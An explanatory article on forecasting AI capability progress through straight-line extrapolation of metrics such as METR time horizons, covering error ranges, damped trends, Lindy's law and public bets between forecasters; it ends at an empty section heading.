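# Straight-line extrapolation and public bets in forecasting AI progress

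## Trend lines, test scores and bets: the background

Straight-line extrapolation is a way to forecast a quantity by plotting its past values against time, usually on a logarithmic scale, then fitting a straight line to them and extending it. The best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In artificial intelligence, the quantity is some measure of what the best systems can do. Some people who forecast this way also bet money on their forecasts in public, at stated odds and under written rules for deciding who has won (the resolution criteria).

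### Turning ability into a number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. In the simplest kind, the tasks are questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage a system answers correctly. These scores are easy to collect, but they are a poor basis for a long trend because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. Two systems that both score 98% may still differ a good deal in ability. Similarly, GPT-2, an early language model from the company OpenAI, was much more capable than its predecessor, but both would score zero on a test of research-level mathematics.

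A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the noise expected from a limited number of questions. They found high or very high saturation on 29 of them. However, their index rises whenever the top models' scores bunch together, even at a low level, so some of the 29 may be benchmarks on which progress has stalled for now and could resume with a new kind of model. When scores are close to the maximum, a plot of raw scores flattens even if the models keep improving.

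One remedy is to join many benchmarks into a single scale, so that a hard new test takes over where an easy old one runs out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They assumed that the score of a model on a benchmark follows the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark climb as capability rises, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With α set to 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%; one unit more brings it to 73%, and a second unit to 88%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that come closest to reproducing all 1,324 scores in the data.

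The formula doesn't include dates, but when Ho and colleagues plotted C for the frontier models (the most capable ones at each date), it rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Epoch AI, the research group where three of them work, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. But a unit of C has no everyday meaning, and a single number hides differences between models. For example, Claude models, made by the company Anthropic, did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, while several of them did worse than predicted on one that involves images.

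The 50% time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled human needs. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the average time of their successful attempts as each task's length. For the other tasks, it relies on estimates. The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results, relating the probability of success to task length. The curve falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which it crosses 50%.

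The hours in a model's time horizon measure how long a task takes a person, though people often misread them as how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. It cannot do everything that takes a person two hours, because the tasks used to measure the horizon come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear goals that a program can check. The figure is also rough. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

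### Why steady growth looks straight

Suppose the best model can handle two-minute tasks today and that this length doubles every six months. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of six months. After three years, the length reaches 128 minutes. On an ordinary chart, the early points lie almost flat along the bottom, and the last step, from 64 to 128, covers more height than all the earlier steps together. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiplications, so the step from 2 to 4 is as tall as the step from 64 to 128, and the points fall on a straight line.

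| Months from start | Steady doubling (minutes) | Its logarithm, base 2 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| 18 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 24 | 32 | 5 | 31 |
| 30 | 64 | 6 | 60 |
| 36 | 128 | 7 | 114 |
| 54 | 1,024 | 10 | 506 |
| 72 | 8,192 | 13 | 891 |

If y₀ is the starting value and T the doubling time, the value after time t is y = y₀ × 2^(t/T). Taking logarithms gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

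The time horizon grows exponentially with the index. Ho and colleagues found that a model's horizon is close to exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its index score, so adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. At their rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon becomes about 7.6 times as long each year. The same progress can therefore look like a steady, modest rise on a chart of the index and a steep upward curve on a chart of horizons.

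The last column of the table follows an S-curve, or sigmoid, which rises ever faster at first, then slows and flattens at a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses an epidemic as its example. Cases multiply while nearly everyone can still catch the disease, then grow more slowly as fewer people are left to infect. In the table, the S-curve stays within 6% of steady doubling for two and a half years, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in a real time horizon. By the end of the sixth year, steady doubling gives a value nine times the S-curve's. METR cites a version of this problem as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data. When only the left-hand part of the curve exists, small changes in the measurements produce wildly different ceilings.

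An out-of-sample test can help choose between candidate curves by comparing their forecasts with data that were not used to make them. Epoch AI ran such tests in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It took four measures of capability and fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a definite date. It scored each curve on the later data, then added one observation to the early part and repeated the process. On three of the four measures, a single straight line scored worse than a pair of lines, one for older models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A lasting change of slope like this is called a trend break.

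Epoch AI fitted the curves without the later data, but the people who chose the curves already knew what had happened, which weakens the test. For example, nobody would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models before such models existed. A forecast published beforehand does not have this problem.

### "Straight lines on graphs"

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, named the outlook behind much of this forecasting in a blog post, *Straight lines on graphs*. It is the intuition that AI progress is not only fast but so regular that extending the line beats most people's guesses. Becker writes that people start out suspicious, make implicit guesses about how things will go, and then notice that the line did better than they did. He does not think debate persuades anyone. In a Latent Space podcast interview, *METR’s Joel Becker on exponential Time Horizon Evals*, he describes a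 2023 slide on which METR sketched the kind of chart it hoped to make one day, with dots scattered loosely up and to the right. The real measurements later fell much closer to a line than the sketched dots.

AI systems are superb at some things and mediocre at others, a difference Becker describes as one of "level". He suggests that the abilities still share a "slope", meaning that they improve at a similar rate. His starting assumption is that writing quality, research taste and other abilities double every three to seven months, as the measured trends do, even where today's systems are far less impressive than they are at competitive programming.

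He cites METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) in support, which estimated horizons in several fields, mostly from published benchmark scores. Horizons in software, science questions and contest mathematics were 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast. That fits Becker's idea well, although METR considers the computer-use figures highly uncertain. Self-driving does not fit, because the horizon of Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months. METR also notes that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave slow fields out of the comparison.

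"Similar" is an imprecise description of exponential rates. Becker's range includes doubling times of both three months and seven months. Over two years, a quantity that doubles every three months grows 256-fold, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold.

He does not literally believe that all the slopes are equal, but he thinks the assumption is a helpful starting point. The METR trend rests on about 20 effective data points, too few to tell a trend break reliably from noise. He also suspects that the tasks METR measures increasingly resemble the tasks companies train their models on, in part because both need answers that a machine can check easily. If so, the trend describes an increasingly narrow range of work, and progress on a more representative set of tasks would be slower. The fourth measure in Epoch AI's comparison slightly supports that suspicion. It showed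 no speed-up on a programming benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data to compare.

Becker offers the post more as an illustration than as evidence. In the interview, he concedes that although progress had stayed exponential, he was wrong about its rate. He had believed in a doubling time of seven months, but Claude Opus 4.5 fell near a trend line with a doubling time of four months, which others had already proposed.

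Opponents reply that lines bend, and *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) supports this by fitting an S-curve to METR's own data. They also reply that a line on a chart may not track anything that matters. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, grants that such lines often hold for another year or two but objects that nobody knows which heights on the chart correspond to which real-world events.

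### Why forecasters bet

A chart seldom settles this dispute, because both sides can accept every point on it and still expect different things next. One example is the argument that followed *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. Its author complained that the METR line had few points and that its slope depended on which systems were included. (In 2026 the author added a note: "It looks like I was wrong!") The post also argued that interest rates would be very high if AI that matches humans were close. A commenter answered that the people who had argued over the same claim once before would have made a lot of money if they had bet on rates. The author replied that anyone who saw a way to make easy money should say so. The commenter said they did, and named call options on the Nasdaq, which are contracts that gain value if American technology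 shares rise.

Much of the appeal of betting is that it turns a vague disagreement into a position that could lose money, which in this case took two replies. The two sides have to agree on a quantity, a date and a way of deciding the winner before either knows the answer, and the odds they accept imply a probability. Betting in public also makes a bad forecast harder to forget. Becker's account of how people change their minds suggests another reason to bet publicly. If people come to trust the trend line by watching their own guesses fail, others can learn from those failures only if the guesses were written down where they could check them.

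Becker was at one time the most profitable trader on Manifold, a prediction market where users buy and sell positions on future events. He says the ranking was mostly due to a single market, so it is weak evidence of general forecasting skill.

The disagreement leaves three questions: whether the trend line will continue, whether it measures what matters, and what bets add that charts and arguments lack.

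## How a straight-line forecast is made and how uncertain it is

To make a straight-line forecast, a forecaster first chooses a metric, a set of models and a start date. These choices often affect the forecast more than the arithmetic, which is simple enough to do in a spreadsheet. The last step is to add an error range, and the range that standard software produces is usually too narrow.

### Choosing what to plot

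A good metric for a straight-line forecast grows by a steady percentage and still has room to grow at the date being forecast. Single benchmarks often run out of room. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. A line through the scores on one benchmark is therefore based on a short period of data and can be extended only a short way into the future.

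The time horizon lasts longer, but its slope depends on the tasks used, much more than on the required success rate. When Kwa and colleagues raised that rate from 50% to 80%, horizons became four to six times shorter, but the doubling time only fell from 207 days to 204. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from open-source software projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the paper's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the time estimates supplied with SWE-bench Verified are too low for the easiest problems, which would make older models look weaker than they were and the line too steep.

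The next choice is which models count as the frontier. Including a small, cheap model would lower the line even if progress hadn't slowed, so forecasters usually plot only the most capable model at each date. These records can't fall, and record scores are often partly due to luck, so the top points tend to be a little too high. METR also warns that it may skip some releases, and a missing record-holder leaves the plotted frontier too low until the next test. METR dates each model by its first public announcement, so if a company holds a finished model back for three months, its point appears three months later on the plot.

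Starting the trend line at an early date gives more data points and a longer record, but it may average over periods in which progress ran at different speeds. A later start date follows the recent pace more closely but leaves few points to fit. A forecaster who has already seen the chart can also unintentionally pick the start date that gives the answer they expect.

### Scores with a maximum

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 50% to 70% in a year. A straight line through the percentages reaches 90% a year later and an impossible 110% the year after that. To avoid this, forecasters fit the line to log(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of the score p. The odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), are 1 at a score of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. Any value of the log-odds corresponds to a score between 0% and 100%, so the line never gives an impossible score. In the example, the log-odds (with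 natural logarithms) rise from 0 to 0.85 in the first year. Adding another 0.85 each year gives scores of 84%, 93% and 97%.

This choice also fits the way METR models success. The curve that METR fits for each model, written out by METR (2026) in a review of its own modelling choices, is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where p is the chance that the model completes a task, h is its 50% time horizon, t is the length of the task, β is the steepness of the curve and σ is the logistic function. Taking log-odds undoes σ and leaves

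log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t).

If the horizon grows exponentially, log h rises in a straight line. The log-odds of success on a task of fixed length also rise in a straight line, as long as β is the same for every model. That condition seems reasonable, since METR found that a single β shared by all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than a separate β for each.

If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, β in the formula is about 0.86, and each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8. If today's model completes a task half the time, the success rate rises to 64% after one doubling, 77% after two, 86% after three and 92% after four.

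Log-odds magnify small differences near the maximum score. On a test of 100 questions, one more correct answer raises the log-odds by 0.04 when the score is 50%, but by 0.70 when it is 98%. Scores near the top should therefore get little weight in the fit. The true ceiling may be below 100%. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect system will score only about 95%, and a line that assumes a ceiling of 100% will overshoot. Guessing creates a floor, which is 25% for questions with four options. A forecaster who knows the real floor and ceiling can rescale the scores to lie between them before taking log-odds.

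### Fitting and extending the line

For a quantity with no maximum, such as the time horizon, the forecaster fits log y = a + bt, where y is the quantity and t is the date. The usual method, least squares, picks the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. With base-2 logarithms, the doubling time is 1/b. The earliest and latest points affect the slope most.

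A forecaster can extend the trend by continuing the fitted line or by drawing a new line with the same slope from the latest point. The two forecasts differ whenever the latest point lies off the fitted line. OpenAI's o3, one of the last models in the original METR fit, was well above the long-run trend, and chance would not easily explain the gap (p = 0.006). A forecaster who continues the fitted line assumes that later models will fall back to the trend, while one who starts from o3 assumes that they will stay as far above it as o3 was.

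### One year ahead from 320 minutes

A forecast can start from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR (2026) estimated its horizon at 320 minutes using a suite of 228 tasks, up from 289 minutes on the earlier suite of 170. The projected horizon a year later is 320 × 2^(365/T) minutes, where T is the doubling time in days. METR has published several values of T, each fitted to different data.

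| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Task suite | Growth in one year | Projection for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | Original, 170 tasks | 3.4-fold | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to November 2025 | Revised, 228 tasks | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to November 2025 | Revised, 228 tasks | 17.4-fold | 93 hours |

The last row uses METR's unrounded figure of 88.6 days. After one year, the slowest rate gives a horizon of 18 hours, a little over two working days, and the fastest gives 93 hours, more than two working weeks. This fivefold gap grows to about 26-fold after two years, when the horizons are 61 and 1,600 hours. Forecasts of dates differ less. A horizon of 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues count as one month of work, arrives in September 2028 at the slowest rate, September 2027 at the middle one and February 2027 at the fastest.

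The start date explains only part of the difference, because the tasks changed as well. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which gives a forecast of 54 hours. With the same start date, the new suite gives 93 hours. The new tasks lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, and both changes steepen the line. METR thinks that the new suite is better overall but that its tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

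The starting value is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from 170 to 729 minutes. At a doubling time of 131 days, those limits grow to about 20 and 84 hours after one year. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the new suite that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. Its later review suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. When the latest model's horizon is lowered, a forecast that starts from it falls by the same percentage.

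### Why the usual error range is too narrow

Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for their doubling time of 207 days. Extrapolating one year from 320 minutes with that interval gives 15 to 24 hours. The projections of 37 and 93 hours from METR's own later fits both fall outside that range.

The interval is narrow because it covers only some sources of error. Kwa and colleagues calculated it by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random thousands of times and refitting the line each time, so it shows how much the slope would vary with a different sample of similar tasks. The slope varies little because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes all the models look better together, which moves the line up without tilting it much. In the paper's forecast of when a one-month horizon will arrive, the 80% interval is only about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. Kwa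 and colleagues state that this interval leaves out most of their uncertainty, which comes from future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

Another weakness of the textbook error formula for a regression is its assumption that the points scatter independently around a fixed line, so that one model being above the line doesn't make the next more likely to be. But when a company finds a better training method, its later models keep the advantage and competitors copy the method. Ten models that share the same discovery contain less information about the long-run slope than ten independent measurements would, but the formula treats them as equivalent.

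### Errors that accumulate

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, offer a model that allows for this. They studied the costs of technologies such as transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. If y is the logarithm of the cost in a given year, their model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where μ is the average yearly change, known as the drift, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. This is a random walk with drift. In a regression, an unusual year is a single point off the line, and the next year owes nothing to it. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the previous one ended, so every shock has a permanent effect.

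To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value and add τ times the average of the past m yearly changes. The error has two sources:

- Each of the τ years to come brings a new shock, and together the shocks contribute a variance of K²τ.
- The estimated drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its own variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which turns that into K²τ²/m.

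The total variance is K²(τ + τ²/m). The second term comes from error in the estimated drift, and it is larger than the first when the horizon τ is longer than the past record of m changes. In practice, the forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, which multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 2 when m is 5 and about 1.07 when m is 33.

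A long record also helps less than regression implies. When the points scatter independently around a line, doubling the length of the record cuts the variance of the slope to about an eighth. In a random walk, doubling the record only halves the variance, because the average yearly change depends only on the first and last values. For example, METR's revised estimates rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or one doubling every 151 days. METR's regression, which uses all the models in between, gives 131 days. Using 151 days instead of 131 lowers the one-year projection from 37 hours to 28.

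Farmer and Lafond work through the case of solar panels, whose price fell by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. With μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 33, the forecast for 2030 has τ = 17 and a variance of

0.15² × (17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.58.

The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.76. The central forecast is 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. The price in 2030 would be higher than in 2013 only if the forecast missed by more than 1.7, or 2.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1%.

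Farmer and Lafond put that probability at about 5% because they correct for momentum. In their data, the random part of one year's change tends to carry over into the next, so shocks accumulate faster than in a pure random walk. They describe this with a parameter θ, which is zero when there is no carry-over. Setting θ to 0.63 raises the standard deviation for solar panels from 0.76 to 1.03.

### Tests on past technologies

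Farmer and Lafond got the value of θ from a large out-of-sample test. For each possible year in the records of 53 technologies, they fitted the model to the five most recent yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but without the correction for momentum the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. With θ at 0.63, the prediction matched well at nearly all horizons, partly because they chose that value to fit these errors. When they estimated θ from the individual technologies and averaged the results, they got only 0.25.

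The forecasts showed no reliable bias towards predicting too much or too little progress up to 11 years ahead. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the line predicted, although few records were long enough to test this. Forecasts improved as the window of past data grew from 4 years to 16, which suggests that the trends were stable enough for old data to remain useful. Some of the records contain clear trend breaks, and the measured errors include the errors these breaks caused.

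The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen reliably over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster partway through the record could not have known which ones to drop, so the test shows how well straight-line forecasts work for technologies whose costs turned out to keep falling.

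In the same data, technologies that improved faster were also noisier, with K close to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log units. The fastest, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 a year. METR's 207-day trend amounts to 1.22 a year, which is outside the range of the data. If the relationship held that far out, K would be about 0.95. With six years of past data, the 95% range around the 18-hour projection would then run from about 2.4 to 135 hours. The lower limit makes no sense for a series of records, since Opus 4.5 was already above five hours. Even so, the calculation gives a rough idea of how much wider the range of 15 to 24 hours should be. The wider range includes 93 hours.

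The horizontal axis can measure production instead of time. Wright's law, which dates from 1936, relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made, while the generalised form of Moore's law relates it to the date. In 2013, Nagy and co-authors tested the forecasts of these and other proposed laws on a set of technologies very close to the one Farmer and Lafond used later. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law not far behind, according to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, typically by 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster than linearly. Farmer and Lafond describe Wright's law and Moore's law as roughly tied. They add that Nagy and co-authors assumed scatter around a fixed line, which made their short-term forecasts less accurate on average than those of the random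 walk.

The near-tie is to be expected if total production grows exponentially, because a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of production (Wright's law) then also falls by a fixed percentage each year (Moore's law). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) compared the two laws' errors, which had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases. Wright's law is therefore a poor check on a forecast from Moore's law.

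### Damped trends

Forecasters of business and economic data often use a damped trend, which starts with the current slope and reduces it at each step, so the forecast flattens as the horizon grows. With a damping factor φ between 0 and 1, the forecast m steps ahead is the current level plus the current trend multiplied by φ + φ² + … + φ^m. Setting φ to 1 gives a straight line. With φ at 0.9, six steps add only 4.2 times the current trend, and the total never exceeds nine times the trend.

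The evidence for damping comes largely from the M competitions, in which the researcher Spyros Makridakis and others tested forecasting methods on large collections of data. *Accuracy of Extrapolation Methods* (Makridakis et al., 1982) used 1,001 series, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. It held back the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series, then compared the forecasts with those values. Straight-line methods typically overshot at long horizons.

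Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, ran a damped trend on the same data. Its average error was 8.3% one step ahead, against 8.7% for the straight line, and 21.7% against 24.8% at 18 steps. The improvement came mainly from avoiding very large misses. The median error, which a few such misses do not affect, fell only from 8.8% to 8.4% over all horizons. Gardner's review *Exponential smoothing* (2006) found that few methods could beat a damped trend applied to every series.

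This evidence applies only partly to technology. The competition data are mainly monthly and quarterly series with erratic trends, whereas the technology records are yearly and were selected for steady improvement. In a smaller sample in the 1985 study, the fitting procedure damped the trend in only about 20% of the yearly series, most of which had strong trends, and the forecasts for yearly series were about as accurate as straight-line ones. It damped more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series, which made their forecasts more accurate. One commercial method in the comparison damped every trend, and its forecasts were far too low when the trend was strong.

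The smaller sample contained only 20 yearly series, however, and later data give the straight line less support. Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, fitted the method to the 3,003 series of the third competition. With one choice of starting values, the fit included damping in 84% of all the series and 71% of the yearly ones. With a second choice, it did so in 70% and 57%. But with the second choice, the most common result for yearly series was a random walk with undamped drift, which is Farmer and Lafond's forecasting model. It was the best fit for 24% of the yearly series and only 1% of the monthly ones. All these percentages are based on which version fitted past data best, and do not directly measure forecasting accuracy.

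Farmer and Lafond's test is more relevant to exponential technology trends than the competitions are. Farmer and Lafond found no reliable overshoot within 11 years, so their test gives no reason to damp a one-year or two-year forecast by default. The more general lesson, to trust a noisy trend less the further it extends, still applies to AI. Damping the logarithm of the time horizon with φ at 0.9 per year would lower the middle projection from 37 hours to 30 after one year and from 255 hours to 146 after two. The one-year reduction is small compared with the effect of changing the start date and task suite, which together moved the projection from 18 hours to 93.

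## Whether a trend that has held is likely to keep holding

Real trends often hold for a while and then bend, unlike a damped trend, which slows from the first step, or a straight line, which never slows. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of how long the current slope will last. In a May 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander argues that people who don't understand what drives AI progress should expect it to continue for about as long as it already has.

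### The argument for persistence

Alexander grants that no exponential trend can continue forever, but he thinks this is nearly useless because it gives no end date. A skeptic therefore has to claim that AI progress will level off soon, and Alexander argues that a trend rarely ends just when somebody happens to be analysing it. He supports this with cases in which forecasters expected a levelling-off that didn't come.

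The best way to predict when a trend will stop is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists often do with an outbreak. AI forecasters understand their process less well. They know how companies build data centres and what these cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data. They also don't know why scaling laws hold, which are the regular relationships between the resources used to train a model and its performance.

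For someone who understands nothing about the process, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will go on for about as long as it has so far. In his example, a visitor who reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago would be astonished to see it erupt within the hour, but an eruption that soon would seem likely if the last one was ten minutes ago.

He concludes that anyone who says AI will never reach some worrying level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't use Lindy's law as their default.

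### Where the 22% comes from

Alexander puts the chance that the AI trend ends within two years at 22%. The calculation starts from the idea that an observer meets a trend at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Let t₀ be the trend's present age and T its total lifetime, which nobody knows yet. The lifetime T exceeds some value t only if the fraction t₀/T is smaller than t₀/t, and the chance of that is t₀/t. So

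P(T > t) = t₀/t.

This is a Pareto distribution with exponent 1. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the rule in 1993.

Alexander counts from 2019, which many people treat as the start of the period when companies improved models mainly by making them bigger, so the trend was 7 years old in 2026. The probability that it reaches age 9 is 7/9, or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends within two years. The probability that it reaches age 14 is 7/14, or 50%, so the median is that the trend lasts as long again, another seven years. The distribution is extremely wide, and the middle 95% runs from about nine more weeks to 273 more years.

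Under this rule, the mean remaining lifetime is infinite, because the chance of survival falls too slowly over time. The mean equals the area under the survival curve t₀/t from the present onwards. Up to a date t, that area is t₀ × ln(t/t₀), which grows without limit as t increases.

This matters because Alexander states the law in terms of what happens "on average". Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, points out that the mean and median remaining lifetime cannot both always equal the present age. If the mean does, a trend of age t₀ has a (t₀/t)² chance of surviving to age t. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is then 1 − 49/81, or 40%, and its median remaining lifetime is 2.9 years. Alexander's figure of 22% assumes instead that the median equals the present age.

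The start date matters even more.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years (exponent 1) | Same chance with exponent 2 | Median end date (exponent 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 12.5% | 23% | 2040 |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% | 2033 |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% | 2028 |

There are reasonable arguments for all three dates. Many researchers date modern AI from 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Alexander himself calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, along with the trend break in Epoch AI's data.

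Alexander's explanation of the geysers supports counting from 2024, because it depends on the time since the trend last changed shape. If the 2024 trend break was real, his rule gives an even chance of another change by 2028. A change of shape can also be a speed-up, so neither 50% nor 22% is the probability that AI progress slows down.

### When the observer does not arrive at random

Forecasters notice a trend after it has grown fast for long enough to look impressive. Suppose they notice it at a random moment in the last two-thirds of its life. The median fraction of its life already past is then 2/3, so the median remaining time is half its present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is three and a half years, and the chance of ending within two years is 33%, compared with 22% if the moment were random over its whole life. If forecasters instead lose interest in old trends, the bias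 goes the other way.

In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) makes a more basic objection, which applies even when the moment is random. Suppose every trend lasts exactly ten years, and someone observes many trends in progress at one moment. Half are less than five years old, so half have more time ahead of them than behind them, as Gott's rule predicts. But a trend known to be seven years old has exactly three years left. People would only want to use the rule when they know a particular trend's age, but by then it no longer applies, because it describes the whole collection.

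Once an observer knows a trend's age, the prediction depends on their prior beliefs about how long such trends last. If S(t) is the prior chance that such a trend lasts at least t years, the chance that one of age t₀ reaches age t is S(t)/S(t₀). This matches Gott's rule, t₀/t, only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that no lifetime is typical. Caves accepts the rule in that case but says people can easily find typical time scales for most human activities.

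To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his physics department. In 1999 he offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its age, and he gave Gott odds of two to one. Under Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of living that long, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 in total. Gott declined, saying that he didn't bet and that the rule applied only to a dog picked at random from the list. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

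Gott's rule has had successes too. Ord reports that Gott applied it to the 44 Broadway plays that were running on the day his paper appeared. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% range. But the upper end of that range is about 1,500 times the lower end, so this was an easy test. Ord also shows that if people estimated each person's remaining years as equal to their age, in every year of that person's life, half of the estimates would be too high and half too low. They would still be bad estimates, since they would give a baby a few months and a ninety-year-old another ninety years.

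### A version that does not need a random moment

Ord gives another derivation, which he traces to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start. After the trend has lasted n years, the chance that it ends in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For a seven-year-old trend, this is 1/9, and if the trend lasts through that year, the chance for the following year is 1/10. The chance that it lasts through both years is 8/9 × 9/10, or 80%, so the chance that it ends within two years is 20%, close to Alexander's 22%.

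This derivation also explains why a trend's age should matter. If the yearly risk of the trend ending were high, it would probably have ended already, so each year it survives is evidence that the risk is low, even if the risk doesn't fall over time.

This argument for Lindy's law is better than the random-moment argument, but it relies on an assumption about how the risk changes. Ord finds that life expectancy can still grow with age if the risk rises as a power of age, such as its square, but not if it rises exponentially, as it does in human old age. He also finds that the effect eventually fades if the risk cannot be arbitrarily close to zero.

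An exponential trend that uses up resources may resemble human aging more than Laplace's example. An industry that spends 0.1% of world output on computing and triples its spending every year would need all of the world's output in a little over six years, however long the trend had already lasted. The risk that the trend ends is low at first and climbs steeply near the limit.

### How much forecasters know about AI's inputs

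Forecasters can measure the chips, electricity, money and researchers that go into AI progress, so by Caves's standard AI is not a case of total ignorance. Alexander agrees that people should use a model if they trust one. He reports that forecasters who study the inputs expect companies to keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. After that, progress might speed up if AI systems help improve their successors.

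If those forecasters are right about the inputs, the chance of a slowdown within two years is probably below the 22% that Lindy's law gives, because companies plan data centres and order chips well in advance. The chance of a slowdown within seven years could easily be above the law's 50%, because spending and power use cannot keep multiplying for that long.

Engineering and financial estimates of inputs such as data centres do not settle whether a trend will continue, because researchers may also learn to get more out of the same inputs. Those improvements are much harder to predict than data centre construction, and Lindy's law still has some use for them. A forecaster could apply it to the rate at which researchers improve their methods, and use engineering and financial estimates for the rest.

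The odds under Lindy's law also don't depend on how large the plotted number becomes. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, seven more years would raise a time horizon of 320 minutes to about 4 million hours, or 2,000 years of full-time work for one person. Under the law, this has an even chance of happening, the same as seven more years of very slow growth would.

### How S-curves can add up to a straight line

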